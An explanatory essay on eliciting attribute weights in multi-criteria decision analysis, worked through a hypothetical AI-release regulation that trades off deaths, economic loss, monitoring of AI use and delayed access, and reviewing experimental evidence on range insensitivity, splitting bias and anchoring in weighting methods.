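The guide also tries to prevent double counting. For a cyberattack, one criterion covers only the unwanted access to computer systems, and analysts score any disruption, unrest or costs under other criteria. A break-in therefore counts as a harm even if the intruder does nothing with the access, which is right only if the Dutch value control of their networks for its own sake.

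Deaths and damage to democracy can both be rated E without being equally bad. Comparing them requires a judgment about weights, and choosing equal weights is also a judgment. If an analyst gave all 18 criteria the same weight, deaths would get less than 6% of the total, while the international legal order would get 28% only because the network divided it into five criteria. The question matters beyond the national government. In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, a review based on decision theory, Vlek (2013) reported that more than 100 Dutch or British provinces and counties had regional assessments.

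People can also disagree about what harms democracy in the first place, in a way they don't about what counts as a death. The government sent parliament a new edition of the assessment on 16 October 2026 (1848.nl, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026*, 2026). Less than a month later, an MP for the party Forum voor Democratie questioned the justice minister about one of its scenarios, which concerns infiltration of public administration. In that scenario, a "radical anti-establishment party" wins local elections and gains a majority on a handful of councils (Van Houwelingen, *De Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026*, 2026). Some voters would see such a victory as democracy at work.

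An AI regulator can avoid part of this problem by using a scale that describes the rules a policy would impose and leaves people to judge how bad those rules are. Such a scale is narrower than "damage to democracy", but different assessors are more likely to give the same policy the same score.

### The running example

Suppose a regulator is choosing a limit on the release of frontier AI models. The attributes and ranges below are invented to show how the method works.

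| Attribute | Best level | Worst level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 10,000 | People killed anywhere in the world by AI misuse or accidents within five years of the decision |
| Economic loss | $0 | $500 billion | Damage, theft and disruption caused by AI over the same period, without any money value for deaths |
| Civil liberties | Level 0 | Level 4 | Monitoring required to enforce the limit, for five years after the public gets access |
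| Delay of general access | 0 months | 24 months | Time the public waits for models of a given ability, compared with having no limit |

Delay stands for all the lost benefits, including slower growth and the deaths of patients who would have had better treatment. The first row excludes those deaths to avoid counting them twice. The example assumes that people eventually get access, so they lose only the benefits they miss while waiting.

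The five levels of the liberties scale are:

| Level | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| 0 | No new monitoring of anyone's use of AI. |
| 1 | Companies must check the identity of customers who want access to the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced help with virology, but need not record what they do. |
| 2 | Companies must check the identity of everyone who uses a frontier model and automatically scan for signs of serious crime. The government needs a court order to see what the scans find. |
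| 3 | Companies must keep records of everything people do with frontier models and report suspicious use to the government, without a court order. |
| 4 | The government monitors private AI use in general, including models that people run on their own computers, whether or not it suspects them of anything. |

The set leaves out injuries and environmental damage, and its liberties scale doesn't cover governments that use AI to spy on people for other reasons. Its ranges also exclude the worst disasters. If a decision might affect the chance of a million deaths, the regulator would have to widen the range for deaths and ask people to weigh the attributes again.

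## How swing weighting turns judgments into tradeoffs

The running example measures its four attributes in deaths, dollars, levels and months, so a regulator can't add them up without converting each one to a common scale and deciding how much weight to give each scale. Most supporters of multi-criteria decision analysis use swing weighting to set these weights, according to the manual from the Department for Communities and Local Government.

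### The additive value model

Swing weights are part of the additive value model, which Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe as the most common model in the field. For any number of attributes, the formula for an option's overall score is:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ), where Σ wᵢ = 1

The sign Σ means "add up over all the attributes", and i stands for each attribute in turn. The option would produce level xᵢ on that attribute, such as 3,000 deaths, and the value function vᵢ converts this level to a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If vᵢ is linear, 3,000 deaths on a range from 0 to 10,000 score 0.7. The attribute's swing weight is wᵢ. Because the weights add to 1, V is 0 for an option that is worst on every attribute and 1 for an option that is best on every attribute.

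### Why a weight depends on its range

An attribute's weight is the amount V rises when that attribute moves from its worst level to its best. Suppose deaths have a weight of 0.40 and economic loss 0.20. With the ranges in the running example, preventing 10,000 deaths is then worth twice as much as preventing a loss of $500 billion, so each death is equivalent to a loss of $100 million.

If an analyst narrows the range for deaths to 1,000 but keeps the same weights, preventing 1,000 deaths becomes worth twice as much as preventing the $500 billion loss, so each death is equivalent to $1 billion. To keep the original $100 million per death, the analyst would have to cut the weight on deaths to about 0.06 and raise the others in proportion. The weight would be lower because the range is narrower, not because anyone cared less about human life.

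"How important are lives compared with money?" is the wrong question because it leaves out the ranges of deaths and losses being compared. Parnell and Trainor call it "an inadequately defined question". Someone who answers "twice as important" might be valuing a life at $100 million or at $1 billion, depending on the ranges, and probably has no ranges in mind. Parnell and Trainor also report that their students say they understand swing weights, then go back to judging importance by intuition.

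The manual gives the example of a family choosing a toaster. Fred cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist does this well. So the family gives the small remaining difference in evenness half the weight of a £12 difference in price.

The psychologist Ward Edwards made the same mistake in SMART, a simple rating method he published in 1977, which had people rate the importance of each attribute without considering its range. In *SMARTS and SMARTER* (1994), Edwards and Barron replaced it with a version based on swings. They said the error made the original method "not intellectually acceptable" (quoted in Parnell and Trainor).

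Analysts can take the ranges from the options being compared. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, did this for the future energy supply of a German university. They generated 691 possible systems with a computer model, predicted how each would perform on 11 attributes, and set each attribute's range from the worst prediction to the best. They then interviewed students, staff, managers and others to get swing weights, and nobody had to weigh an improvement that no system could deliver. A regulator can't list every AI model it will have to judge, so it needs fixed ranges wide enough for future cases, and new weights if a case falls outside them.

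### From scores to weights

Suppose the regulator appoints a panel to weigh the four attributes. An analyst asks the members to imagine every attribute at its worst level: AI kills 10,000 people and causes $500 billion in damage over five years, the public waits two years for new models, and the government then monitors private AI use in general. The analyst asks which one attribute they would move to its best level. They choose to prevent the deaths, so the swing from worst to best on deaths scores 100.

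The analyst then asks how much each of the other improvements is worth compared with preventing 10,000 deaths, which is scored at 100. The panel judges that eliminating the delay is worth 60% as much, preventing the economic loss 50%, and removing the monitoring 40%. The four scores add up to 250, and dividing each by 250 gives the weights.

| Attribute | Swing | Score | Weight | Equivalent in deaths, with linear scales |
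|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10,000 to 0 | 100 | 0.40 | – |
| Delay | 24 months to 0 | 60 | 0.24 | 250 per month |
| Economic loss | $500 billion to $0 | 50 | 0.20 | 10 per $1 billion |
| Civil liberties | Level 4 to level 0 | 40 | 0.16 | 4,000 for the full swing |

The exchange rates in the last column come from dividing each weight by the number of units in its range. One death lowers V by 0.40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00004. A loss of $1 billion lowers it by 0.20 ÷ 500, or 0.0004, ten times as much as one death, so one death is equivalent to a loss of $100 million. A month of delay lowers V by 0.24 ÷ 24, or 0.01, as much as 250 deaths. The full liberties swing changes V by 0.16, as much as 4,000 deaths.

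The regulator can now compare policies. Suppose it is choosing between two limits and knows exactly what each would lead to, so its attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice.

| | Strict limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Economic loss | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Civil liberties | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Delay | 6 months | None |
| V | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The strict limit scores 0.8 on deaths, 0.8 on economic loss, 0.5 on liberties and 0.75 on delay. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.74. The strict limit wins by 0.02, which is equivalent to 500 deaths.

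### Checking the exchange rates

The panel's scores, the ranges and the linear scales together imply that one death is as bad as losing $100 million. The panel never stated this tradeoff itself, so it should check whether it agrees before anyone relies on the weights.

The panel's figure of $100 million per death is about seven times the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, and more than four times the top of the health department's range. The panel may have scored economic loss at 50 because money seemed about half as important as lives, without thinking about how much $500 billion is. People in experiments often neglect ranges in this way. The analyst can test for this by repeating the question with a range of $100 billion. On a linear scale, a panel that gave 50 to preventing a $500 billion loss should give 10 to preventing a $100 billion loss.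 If it still gives 50, it is rating the importance of money in general. Its answers would then imply $20 million per death, so the analyst's choice of range would have changed the value of a life fivefold.

The panel could also defend its figure. The official value comes from small risks that people choose to run, often in return for money, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have had no say in the risk and no share of the profits. The economic loss might also be spread over so many people that each loses little, since $500 billion over five years is about 0.1% of the world's output each year. These are reasons to go above $14.2 million, but not to choose $100 million in particular.

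A weaker defence of raising the weight on deaths would be that one disaster killing 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths. The deaths attribute is a total over five years, and on a linear scale each death has the same value. Raising the weight would therefore also raise the value of preventing a death in a small accident.

Suppose the panel adopts the official figure. At $14.2 million each, 10,000 deaths are equivalent to $142 billion, so the panel must accept that losing $500 billion is about 3.5 times as bad as 10,000 deaths. It can then no longer hold both of its earlier judgments about the delay, that it is 60% as bad as the deaths and 20% worse than the economic loss. If the panel keeps the comparison with deaths, a month of delay is still equivalent to 250 deaths. If it keeps the comparison with money, a month is equivalent to $25 billion, or about 1,760 deaths. The official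 figure can't determine which comparison to keep, because it only converts between deaths and money.

The panel can check the figure of 250 deaths separately. It amounts to 3,000 deaths per year of delay, fewer than the 5,000 lives a year that the treatment imagined earlier would save. Someone who expects AI to help discover such a treatment, and who cares equally about its patients and the victims of AI misuse, should score the two-year delay at least 100, because it would lead to as many deaths as the worst level of the deaths attribute.

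For liberties, the full swing equals 4,000 deaths, or $400 billion at the panel's original rate. If a billion people were monitored for five years, that would come to $80 per person per year. A panel member who would pay more than that to keep the government from monitoring their own AI use has a reason to raise the score for liberties, though many of the people affected would be much poorer than the panel member.

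The panel can also check its scores by comparing groups of swings. The scores for delay (60) and liberties (40) add up to the score for deaths (100), so the panel should be indifferent between preventing 10,000 deaths and removing both the two-year delay and the monitoring. If it would clearly prefer to prevent the deaths, at least one of those two scores is too high.

A regulator also needs a record of its reasons. Parnell and Trainor designed the swing weight matrix, a grid whose columns show how important an attribute is to the decision and whose rows show how much it varies. Each attribute goes in one cell, and an attribute that is both more important and more variable than another must get a higher weight. The US Army used the matrix in 2005 to help compare about 100 bases when deciding which to close. The matrix makes the reasons easier to inspect, but separating importance from range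 could bring back the confusion that swing weighting is meant to prevent, so users have to define "important" for the particular decision.

### Scales that are not linear

A linear liberties scale treats each new level of monitoring as an equal loss, which the panel may not accept. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, show how to elicit unequal steps with the example of a doctor who has several job offers. She ranks five cities by how much she would like to live there. Her favourite, San Francisco, scores 100 and her least favourite, Ann Arbor, scores 0. She places Boston at 60, Los Angeles at 40 and Chicago at 15. The gaps matter as much as the order, so moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) would be a much bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points).

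Suppose the panel does the same for monitoring and scores levels 0 to 4 at 100, 95, 55, 20 and 0, because it hardly minds checking the identity of people who want advanced help with virology but does mind scanning everyone's use. The full swing is still equivalent to 4,000 deaths, but the step from level 1 to level 2 now accounts for 1,600 of them, up from 1,000. This reverses the choice between the two limits, even though the panel has not changed its mind about the weights or the facts. The strict limit, which requires level 2, now scores 0.748, and the loose one scores 0.752.

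For attributes with natural units, the analyst can look for the midvalue, the level that divides the range into two equally valuable improvements. For delay, the panel picks a length such that shortening the wait from 24 months to that length is as valuable as eliminating the rest. If the panel picks 12 months, the scale is linear. If it picks 16, perhaps because it expects AI to become more useful over time, then 16 months scores 0.5. Each of the first 16 months is then equivalent to about 190 deaths, on average, and each of the last eight to 375. Asking for the midvalue of each half gives more points on the curve.

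Smith and Dyer warn that this question is harder than it looks. Strictly, the panel should find the delay for which it would accept as many extra deaths to cut the wait from 24 months to that delay as to cut it from that delay to zero. Almost nobody asks the question this way because it is so difficult. Analysts usually ask people to compare the two improvements directly, without mentioning deaths or any other attribute. This works only if delay has difference independence, which means that an improvement in delay is equally large whatever the levels of the other attributes.

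Preferential independence, the condition for using an additive model, does not guarantee this. In Smith and Dyer's example, someone values a life by multiplying its quality of health by the square root of its length and by a term for consumption, so the same gain in health adds more value to a longer life. Asked for the midpoint in value between health of 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. But an additive model can represent the same preferences only by adding logarithms, which puts the midpoint at about 0.45. An analyst who used 0.6 in the additive model could rank some lives in the wrong order.

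The corresponding question for AI is whether getting a model a year earlier would be as big an improvement with general monitoring as without it. If people would value the earlier model less under monitoring, the analyst should redefine the attributes or use a formula that multiplies some of them together. For simplicity, the running example keeps linear scales from here on.

Some economists have doubted that comparisons of improvements mean anything. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who wrote that if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". People could really have to choose which attribute to improve first, but they wouldn't have to give an improvement a score of 60. This is a good reason to take the exchange rates seriously, since they turn the scores back into choices. For example, if someone's scores imply that preventing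 a death is worth $100 million, but they would reject a policy that costs $90 billion and prevents 1,000 deaths, their scores don't match their choices.

### Starting from a plausible situation

Swing weighting also starts from an unrealistic situation. In the running example, the panel has to imagine the strictest monitoring and the longest delay alongside the highest death toll, even though monitoring and delay are supposed to prevent deaths. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, argue that experts may find such extreme combinations hard to judge. They propose starting from a realistic situation and comparing small changes to it.

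One study used swing weighting to compare ways of eradicating an invasive crayfish found in Sweden. For each attribute, such as cost or harm to wildlife, an expert with more than 30 years of experience chose two levels that he felt able to compare. He then judged that, of the changes from the better level to the worse, making the work more difficult would matter most. To score the other changes, he compared each one with a gamble that carried some chance of the more difficult work. His answers implied that the greater harm to wildlife was 35% to 60% as bad as the more difficult work, and the higher cost 4% to 10% as bad. These ranges, together with wide ranges for the probabilities, were enough to rule out three of the six options.

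An AI panel could use ranges in the same way. If it could say only that preventing the $500 billion loss was worth between 40 and 60, that would imply a value of $83 million to $125 million per death. The regulator could then check whether the same policy ranks best across the whole range. Sahlin and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how well their procedure would work in practice. Their expert found the gambles difficult to think about, and they recommend using a trained facilitator.

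### Other ways to elicit tradeoffs

| Method | Question | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | How valuable is each worst-to-best improvement, compared with the most valuable one? | A weight for every attribute | People can judge how many times more valuable one improvement is than another |
| Direct tradeoffs | How much of one attribute would exactly offset a given change in another? | Exchange rates, and weights if the value functions are known | People can find the point at which they are indifferent |
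| Even swaps | The same, but starting from the real options | A choice between those options | There are few enough options to work through by hand |
| SMARTER | In what order would you make the worst-to-best improvements? | Approximate weights | All weights that fit the order are equally plausible |
| Analytic hierarchy process | In each pair of attributes, which matters more, and how strongly? | Weights and a measure of inconsistency | People have the same ranges in mind and can express ratios on the scale provided |
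| Discrete choice experiment | Which of these packages would you choose? | Average exchange rates for a population, with margins of error | People consider every attribute, and would choose the same way in reality |

**Direct tradeoffs.** An analyst can also ask the panel for value tradeoffs directly. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, considers them essential to good decisions with several objectives and identifies 12 mistakes people often make in setting them. Suppose two policies involve the same delay and monitoring, but one leads to 10,000 deaths and no economic loss, while the other leads to fewer deaths and a $500 billion loss. The analyst varies the number of deaths under the second policy until the panel finds the two equally bad. If that happens at 5,000, the panel treats the 5,000 deaths avoided as equivalent to $500 billion, or $100 million each. Three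 such comparisons, each between deaths and a different attribute, would determine all four weights.

With direct tradeoff questions, the panel can't avoid noticing the price it puts on a life. But an exact point of indifference is hard to find, and people may give a round number to end the questioning. Direct questions and swing weighting work well together. The panel can give swing scores first and then check them with a few direct questions.

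**Even swaps.** In *Even swaps*, John Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa proposed a way to choose between options without weights. You change one option on two attributes at once, so that the gain on one offsets the loss on the other, and repeat this until the options differ on only one attribute. In the example of the strict and loose limits, eliminating the strict limit's six-month delay is worth 1,500 deaths to the panel, so a version with no delay and 3,500 deaths would be equally good. The panel can then raise the economic loss to $200 billion in exchange for 1,000 fewer deaths, and relax monitoring to level 1 in exchange for 1,000 more. The two limits now differ only in deaths, with 3,500 under the strict limit and 4,000 under the loose one, so the panel should choose the strict limit.

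These swaps use the linear exchange rates, so the gap is again 500 deaths. A panel without weights would judge each swap separately and could use a different rate each time. Smith and Dyer note that this method doesn't require a particular formula for people's preferences, but is difficult when there are many options. The panel would also have to make new swaps for each new option, so the method suits a single decision about one model better than a general limit for models that don't exist yet.

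**SMARTER**, Edwards and Barron's simplest method, needs only a ranking of the swings. The analyst converts the ranking to weights with a fixed formula, which *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) also gives. For K attributes, the weight of the attribute ranked r is (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/K) ÷ K. This is the attribute's average weight across all the sets of weights that fit the ranking.

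The panel ranked deaths first, followed by delay, economic loss and liberties, which gives weights of about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. With these weights, each death is equivalent to about $179 million, and the full liberties swing is equivalent to 1,200 deaths instead of 4,000. The panel ranked the swings the same way in both cases, so the formula accounts for the entire difference. SMARTER is useful when people can agree only on an order, but its exchange rates are too arbitrary to justify a limit that trades lives for liberties.

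*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and an eigenvalue calculation combines their answers into priorities. The usual scale runs from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for extreme importance. The repeated comparisons allow a check on consistency. For example, someone who considers deaths twice as important as delay, and delay twice as important as liberties, should consider deaths four times as important as liberties.

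However, the usual questions are about importance, so the answers have no clear meaning without ranges. A judgment that lives are "strongly" more important than money scores 5. With the ranges in the running example, this implies $250 million per death. If the range for deaths were 1,000, the same answer would imply $2.5 billion per death. The analyst could avoid this by asking about swings instead. In the method's original form, adding a new option can also reverse the ranking of two existing ones, which would be awkward for a regulator that had already approved one of them.

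The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Four attributes need six comparisons, but the 11 in Bergup and colleagues' study would need 55. Swing weighting needs only ten scores for 11 attributes, once people have picked the most valuable swing. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) considers the two methods equally sound technically, but prefers swing weighting because it needs fewer comparisons and is easier for non-experts to follow.

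In a **discrete choice experiment**, researchers ask hundreds or thousands of people to choose between packages of consequences, usually several times with different levels of each consequence. A statistical model then estimates how much each consequence affects the chance that people choose a package. Suppose the estimated effect is –0.3 for every 1,000 deaths and –0.2 for every $100 billion of economic loss. Then 1,000 deaths are equivalent to $150 billion of economic loss, or $150 million per death. In the commonly used logit model, the chance of choosing package A over package B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^–(A – B)), where A and B are the packages' total effects. If A has 1,000 more deaths but $200 billion less economic loss, the difference is 0.1, and just over half of people would choose A.

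Choosing between packages is easier than giving a score, and the researchers can sample the whole public. But respondents often simplify the task, for example by always choosing the package with the fewest deaths, and the model may then greatly overestimate the value they place on life. Surveys also leave little time to explain what level 3 monitoring would involve, whereas a panel can ask questions and revise its answers.

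Analysts can also skip elicitation and try several sets of weights. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) varies the weights on reducing harm, on cost as judged by experts, and on the priorities of members of the public when comparing AI policies. With equal weights, the recommendations tended to include only one or two measures of low to moderate cost. With more weight on reducing harm, they included many more, some of them rated unworkable in the cost assessment, such as requiring social media companies to label every AI-generated post. A regulator can use this method to see which recommendations depend on the weights, but someone still has to decide which weights are right.

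## How reliable elicited weights are

The strict limit in the running example beats the loose one by only 0.02. It does better on deaths and economic loss and worse on delay and monitoring, so it wins only if deaths and economic loss together carry more than about 56% of the weight. The panel gave them 60%, a margin of about four percentage points. In experiments, people's weights often shift by more than that for reasons unrelated to their values.

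### Changing the range

Suppose the analyst widens the range for deaths from 10,000 to 100,000 because AI might do more harm than the panel first considered. The swing on deaths is now ten times as large, so the score for preventing the $500 billion loss should fall from 50 to 5, and the scores for delay and liberties should fall to 6 and 4. If the panel keeps its old scores, it values preventing 100,000 deaths only twice as much as preventing the $500 billion loss, and the implied value per death falls from $100 million to $10 million.

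Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust an attribute's weight when its range changes, but not enough. They measured this with an index that is 0 for someone who ignores the change and 1 for someone who adjusts fully. Monat (2009), reviewing such experiments in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that Von Nitzsch and Weber's results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

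The wording of the question makes a large difference to how much people adjust their weights to the range of each attribute. Fischer (1995) compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. According to Monat, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on an index of range sensitivity, swing weighting 0.62, and direct tradeoffs 0.63 to 0.78. Fischer's explanation is that people pay more attention to ranges when they have to compare a change in one attribute with a change in another. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found swing weights and tradeoffs more sensitive to range than direct ratios or the analytic hierarchy process.

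Swing weighting can still produce large errors. If the panel made 62% of the required correction to its score for economic loss, lowering it from 50 to about 22, each death would be equivalent to $23 million. If it made only 34% of the correction, the score would fall to about 35 and the value to $14 million. That happens to be almost exactly the Department of Transportation's figure, so a panel that checked its answer against it might think its weights were right.

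People may resist adjusting their weights because they already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested this in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, after two experiments in which people were unwilling to change their weights when the list of options changed. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights tied to such an "intuitive range" were no better than the others.

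Beattie and Baron (1991) found no sign that weights responded to the range in five of six experiments. In the sixth, they used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, and the weights did respond. An AI panel may face both situations, because its members already have feelings about deaths and money but have never seen a five-level scale of monitoring. The analyst's choice of levels could therefore affect their answers about liberties much more than their answers about deaths.

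Monat proposes abandoning swing weights. Each person would instead say which levels of an attribute they consider terrible and excellent, which would set the ends of a fixed scale, and then rate how important the attribute is. In a test of car choices with 42 students and staff at an American university, this method ranked a Saturn above a Cavalier for everyone, while swing weighting did so for only 86%. Monat treats the other 14% as errors because the Saturn had slightly better fuel economy and style and cost only $100 more, but it isn't an error to prefer keeping the $100. A fixed scale would help a regulator treat different cases consistently, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths count as "terrible".

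### Insensitivity to large numbers of deaths

If the worst level were the death of everyone alive, about eight billion people, and the panel kept its scores of 100 and 50, each death would count as much as a $125 loss.

People's concern about deaths grows much more slowly than the number of deaths. In a 1993 survey, Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people seemed to value each human life less when more lives were at risk. They asked how many people a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk.

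This matters more for AI than for most regulated risks. Road deaths mostly come a few at a time, and economists can compare survey answers with what people pay for safer cars. An AI regulator has to consider events that might kill thousands or millions. People's feelings are least informative about events of that size, and economists have no purchase data with which to correct the survey answers.

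The error also makes a regulator too lenient about the worst disasters. Suppose the panel would pay $1 trillion to prevent 10,000 deaths, or $100 million per death, but a million deaths feel only twice as bad to its members. The panel would then pay $2 trillion to prevent a million deaths, when the same rate per death implies $100 trillion. A regulator using the $2 trillion figure would accept, for the same benefit, a chance of that disaster 50 times as high as the rate per death allows.

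A curved value function could represent the panel's feelings exactly, but the millionth death would then count for much less than the first, which few people would accept on reflection. People who favour catastrophe aversion want each additional death to count for more than the one before.

An analyst can instead ask about a number of deaths that people can picture, such as 100, and multiply the answer to cover larger death tolls. This assumes that every death counts equally, but the panel can see the assumption and reject it. The method leaves out anything beyond the number of deaths that makes a catastrophe worse, such as the collapse of a government, so the panel would have to weigh that separately.

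### Splitting attributes and the pull towards equal weights

The number of attributes on the list also affects the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988), people weighed three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. They gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. This happened with several methods, though somewhat less when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options.

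One explanation is that people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) uses this assumption in a model for estimating and correcting the bias.

Suppose the weights in the running example are the panel's considered view, but in the interview the panel starts from equal weights and moves only halfway to the considered ones. With four attributes, deaths get 32.5% of the weight instead of 40%, and each death is equivalent to $72 million. If the analyst splits deaths into three attributes, for biological attacks, cyberattacks and accidents, the panel starts with a sixth of the weight on each of the six attributes. The three kinds of death then together get 45%, and each death is equivalent to about $123 million. The loose limit narrowly wins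 with four attributes, but the strict limit wins with six, so someone who wanted a stricter limit could get one by splitting deaths into more attributes.

Group averages can exaggerate how far people tend towards equal weights. If half a panel gives deaths 80% of the weight and liberties 20%, and the other half does the reverse, the average is 50% each, even though no member chose those weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticise earlier experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from such averages. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, looked at individuals and found that splitting an attribute still changed its weight, but could lower it as well as raise it.

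Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five methods of eliciting weights on 146 university students choosing between kinds of public transport. The tendency to weight attributes equally was stronger with swing weighting, SMART and dividing a fixed number of points than with the analytic hierarchy process or the best-worst method. In the best-worst method, people compare the most important attribute with all the others, and then all the others with the least important one.

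Grouping the attributes under broader headings reduced the pull toward equal weights in all five methods. However, weights elicited this way tend to be more unequal anyway, because the analyst multiplies each attribute's weight within its group by the group's weight. Pöyhönen counts this as a separate bias. More unequal weights aren't necessarily more accurate, since some people may care about several attributes equally.

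### Disagreement between methods

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, compared five weighting methods in an online experiment. The 407 participants, mostly students, each named three jobs they might take and chose two to five attributes, such as salary. They then weighted the attributes by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, tradeoffs and the analytic hierarchy process, in random order. The methods agreed on the best job for 69% of participants and on the full ranking for 56%.

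That is fairly good agreement for choosing a job, but a risk limit depends on the exchange rates between attributes, which varied much more. Among people who weighed five attributes, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest averaged 3.5 with swing weighting, 4.8 with tradeoffs, 6.2 with SMART, and just over 7 with the analytic hierarchy process on its usual scale.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace the differences to the numbers people like to use. In swing weighting, participants started by giving 100 to the most important attribute, and 62% used only multiples of ten. In SMART, they started by giving 10 to the least important. Many seemed to use the numbers only to put the attributes in order. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who scores four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 with SMART, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. In the running example, with the attributes in the panel's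 order, these scores would have the following effects:

| | Panel's scores | SMART pattern | Swing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Delay | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Economic loss | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Civil liberties | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Value per death | $100 million | $175 million | $62.5 million |
| Full liberties swing, in deaths | 4,000 | About 1,400 | 7,000 |
| Better limit | Strict | Strict | Loose |

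Only 2% of participants gave any attribute a swing score below 10. The same pattern would be a serious problem with the wider range for deaths, where the correct scores for the other attributes are 4, 5 and 6. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen caution that their participants chose their own attributes and probably left out trivial ones, so they may have had little need for such low scores.

Asking people to compare importance in words instead of numbers doesn't make the weights reliable. In the analytic hierarchy process, which converts verbal comparisons into ratios, some participants used a scale that converted "strongly more important" to 5, and others used one that converted it to 2.33. The two groups chose the phrase about equally often (22% and 18% of the time), so the scale's designer influenced the ratio more than the participants did.

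Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) also compared methods and found that swing weights correlated best with those from SMART. But the weights from "pricing out", in which people say how much money would offset each change, did not correlate with those from any other method. A regulator that checks a panel's swing weights against money values should therefore expect them to disagree, and it won't be able to tell from the disagreement which is wrong. Even a high correlation would not establish that two sets of weights agree, since weights of 3%, 27% and 70% correlate almost perfectly with weights of 31%, 33% and 36%.

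A newer experiment found large gaps between the weights produced by different methods, even among people whose most and least important attributes didn't change from one method to another. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, asked students in Tehran to weigh the cost, time, comfort and environmental effects of travelling across the city. For the 84 students whose choices were consistent in this way, the weight of the top attribute averaged 37% with swing weighting, 43% with SMART and 56% with the best-worst method.

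Rezaei and colleagues attribute the differences to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers. They think the best-worst method is less biased because it has two opposite starting points. Nobody knows the students' true weights, so the experiment can't confirm this. In an earlier study, Rezaei had people estimate quantities that had correct answers. With both SMART and swing weighting, they overestimated the small quantities and underestimated the large ones. This suggests that swing weights are too equal, though judging size is different from judging value. The best-worst method also normally uses a scale from 1 to 9, which may spread the weights out by itself.

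### Whether people have a tradeoff to report

Perhaps these methods disagree because most people don't have an exchange rate between deaths and monitoring until someone asks for one. They work it out during the interview, using whatever ranges and starting numbers the analyst provides. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 paper that people construct their preferences in this way. Some of the best evidence comes from gambles. When offered a bet with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a large prize, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

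In 1993, Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic criticised surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect some part of the environment, because most people have never valued the environment in money. They recommended multi-attribute methods, with which an analyst can help people break the question into parts and build a defensible answer. They compared the analyst to an architect who helps build people's values, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers them.

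Many decision analysts accept this and see careful construction as the purpose of their work. A panel that has discussed what level 3 monitoring would involve, and has checked its scores against real choices, has better grounds for its answer than someone filling in a survey. This is a good defence of the process, but it justifies using the numbers only if different analysts would help the panel reach similar ones. A company could reasonably object to a limit that would have been several times looser if another analyst had run the meeting.

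The panel's approval of its weights is weak evidence that they are reliable. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants saw the results of every method without being told which method produced them, and rated them about equally good, with averages from 2.4 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A more informative test would be to have two analysts interview separate panels drawn from the same population, using different ranges and starting points, and compare the resulting exchange rates.

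### Remedies with measured effects

The clearest improvement comes from asking about swings or tradeoffs instead of importance. In Fischer's experiments, this raised range sensitivity from 0.12 to at least 0.62.

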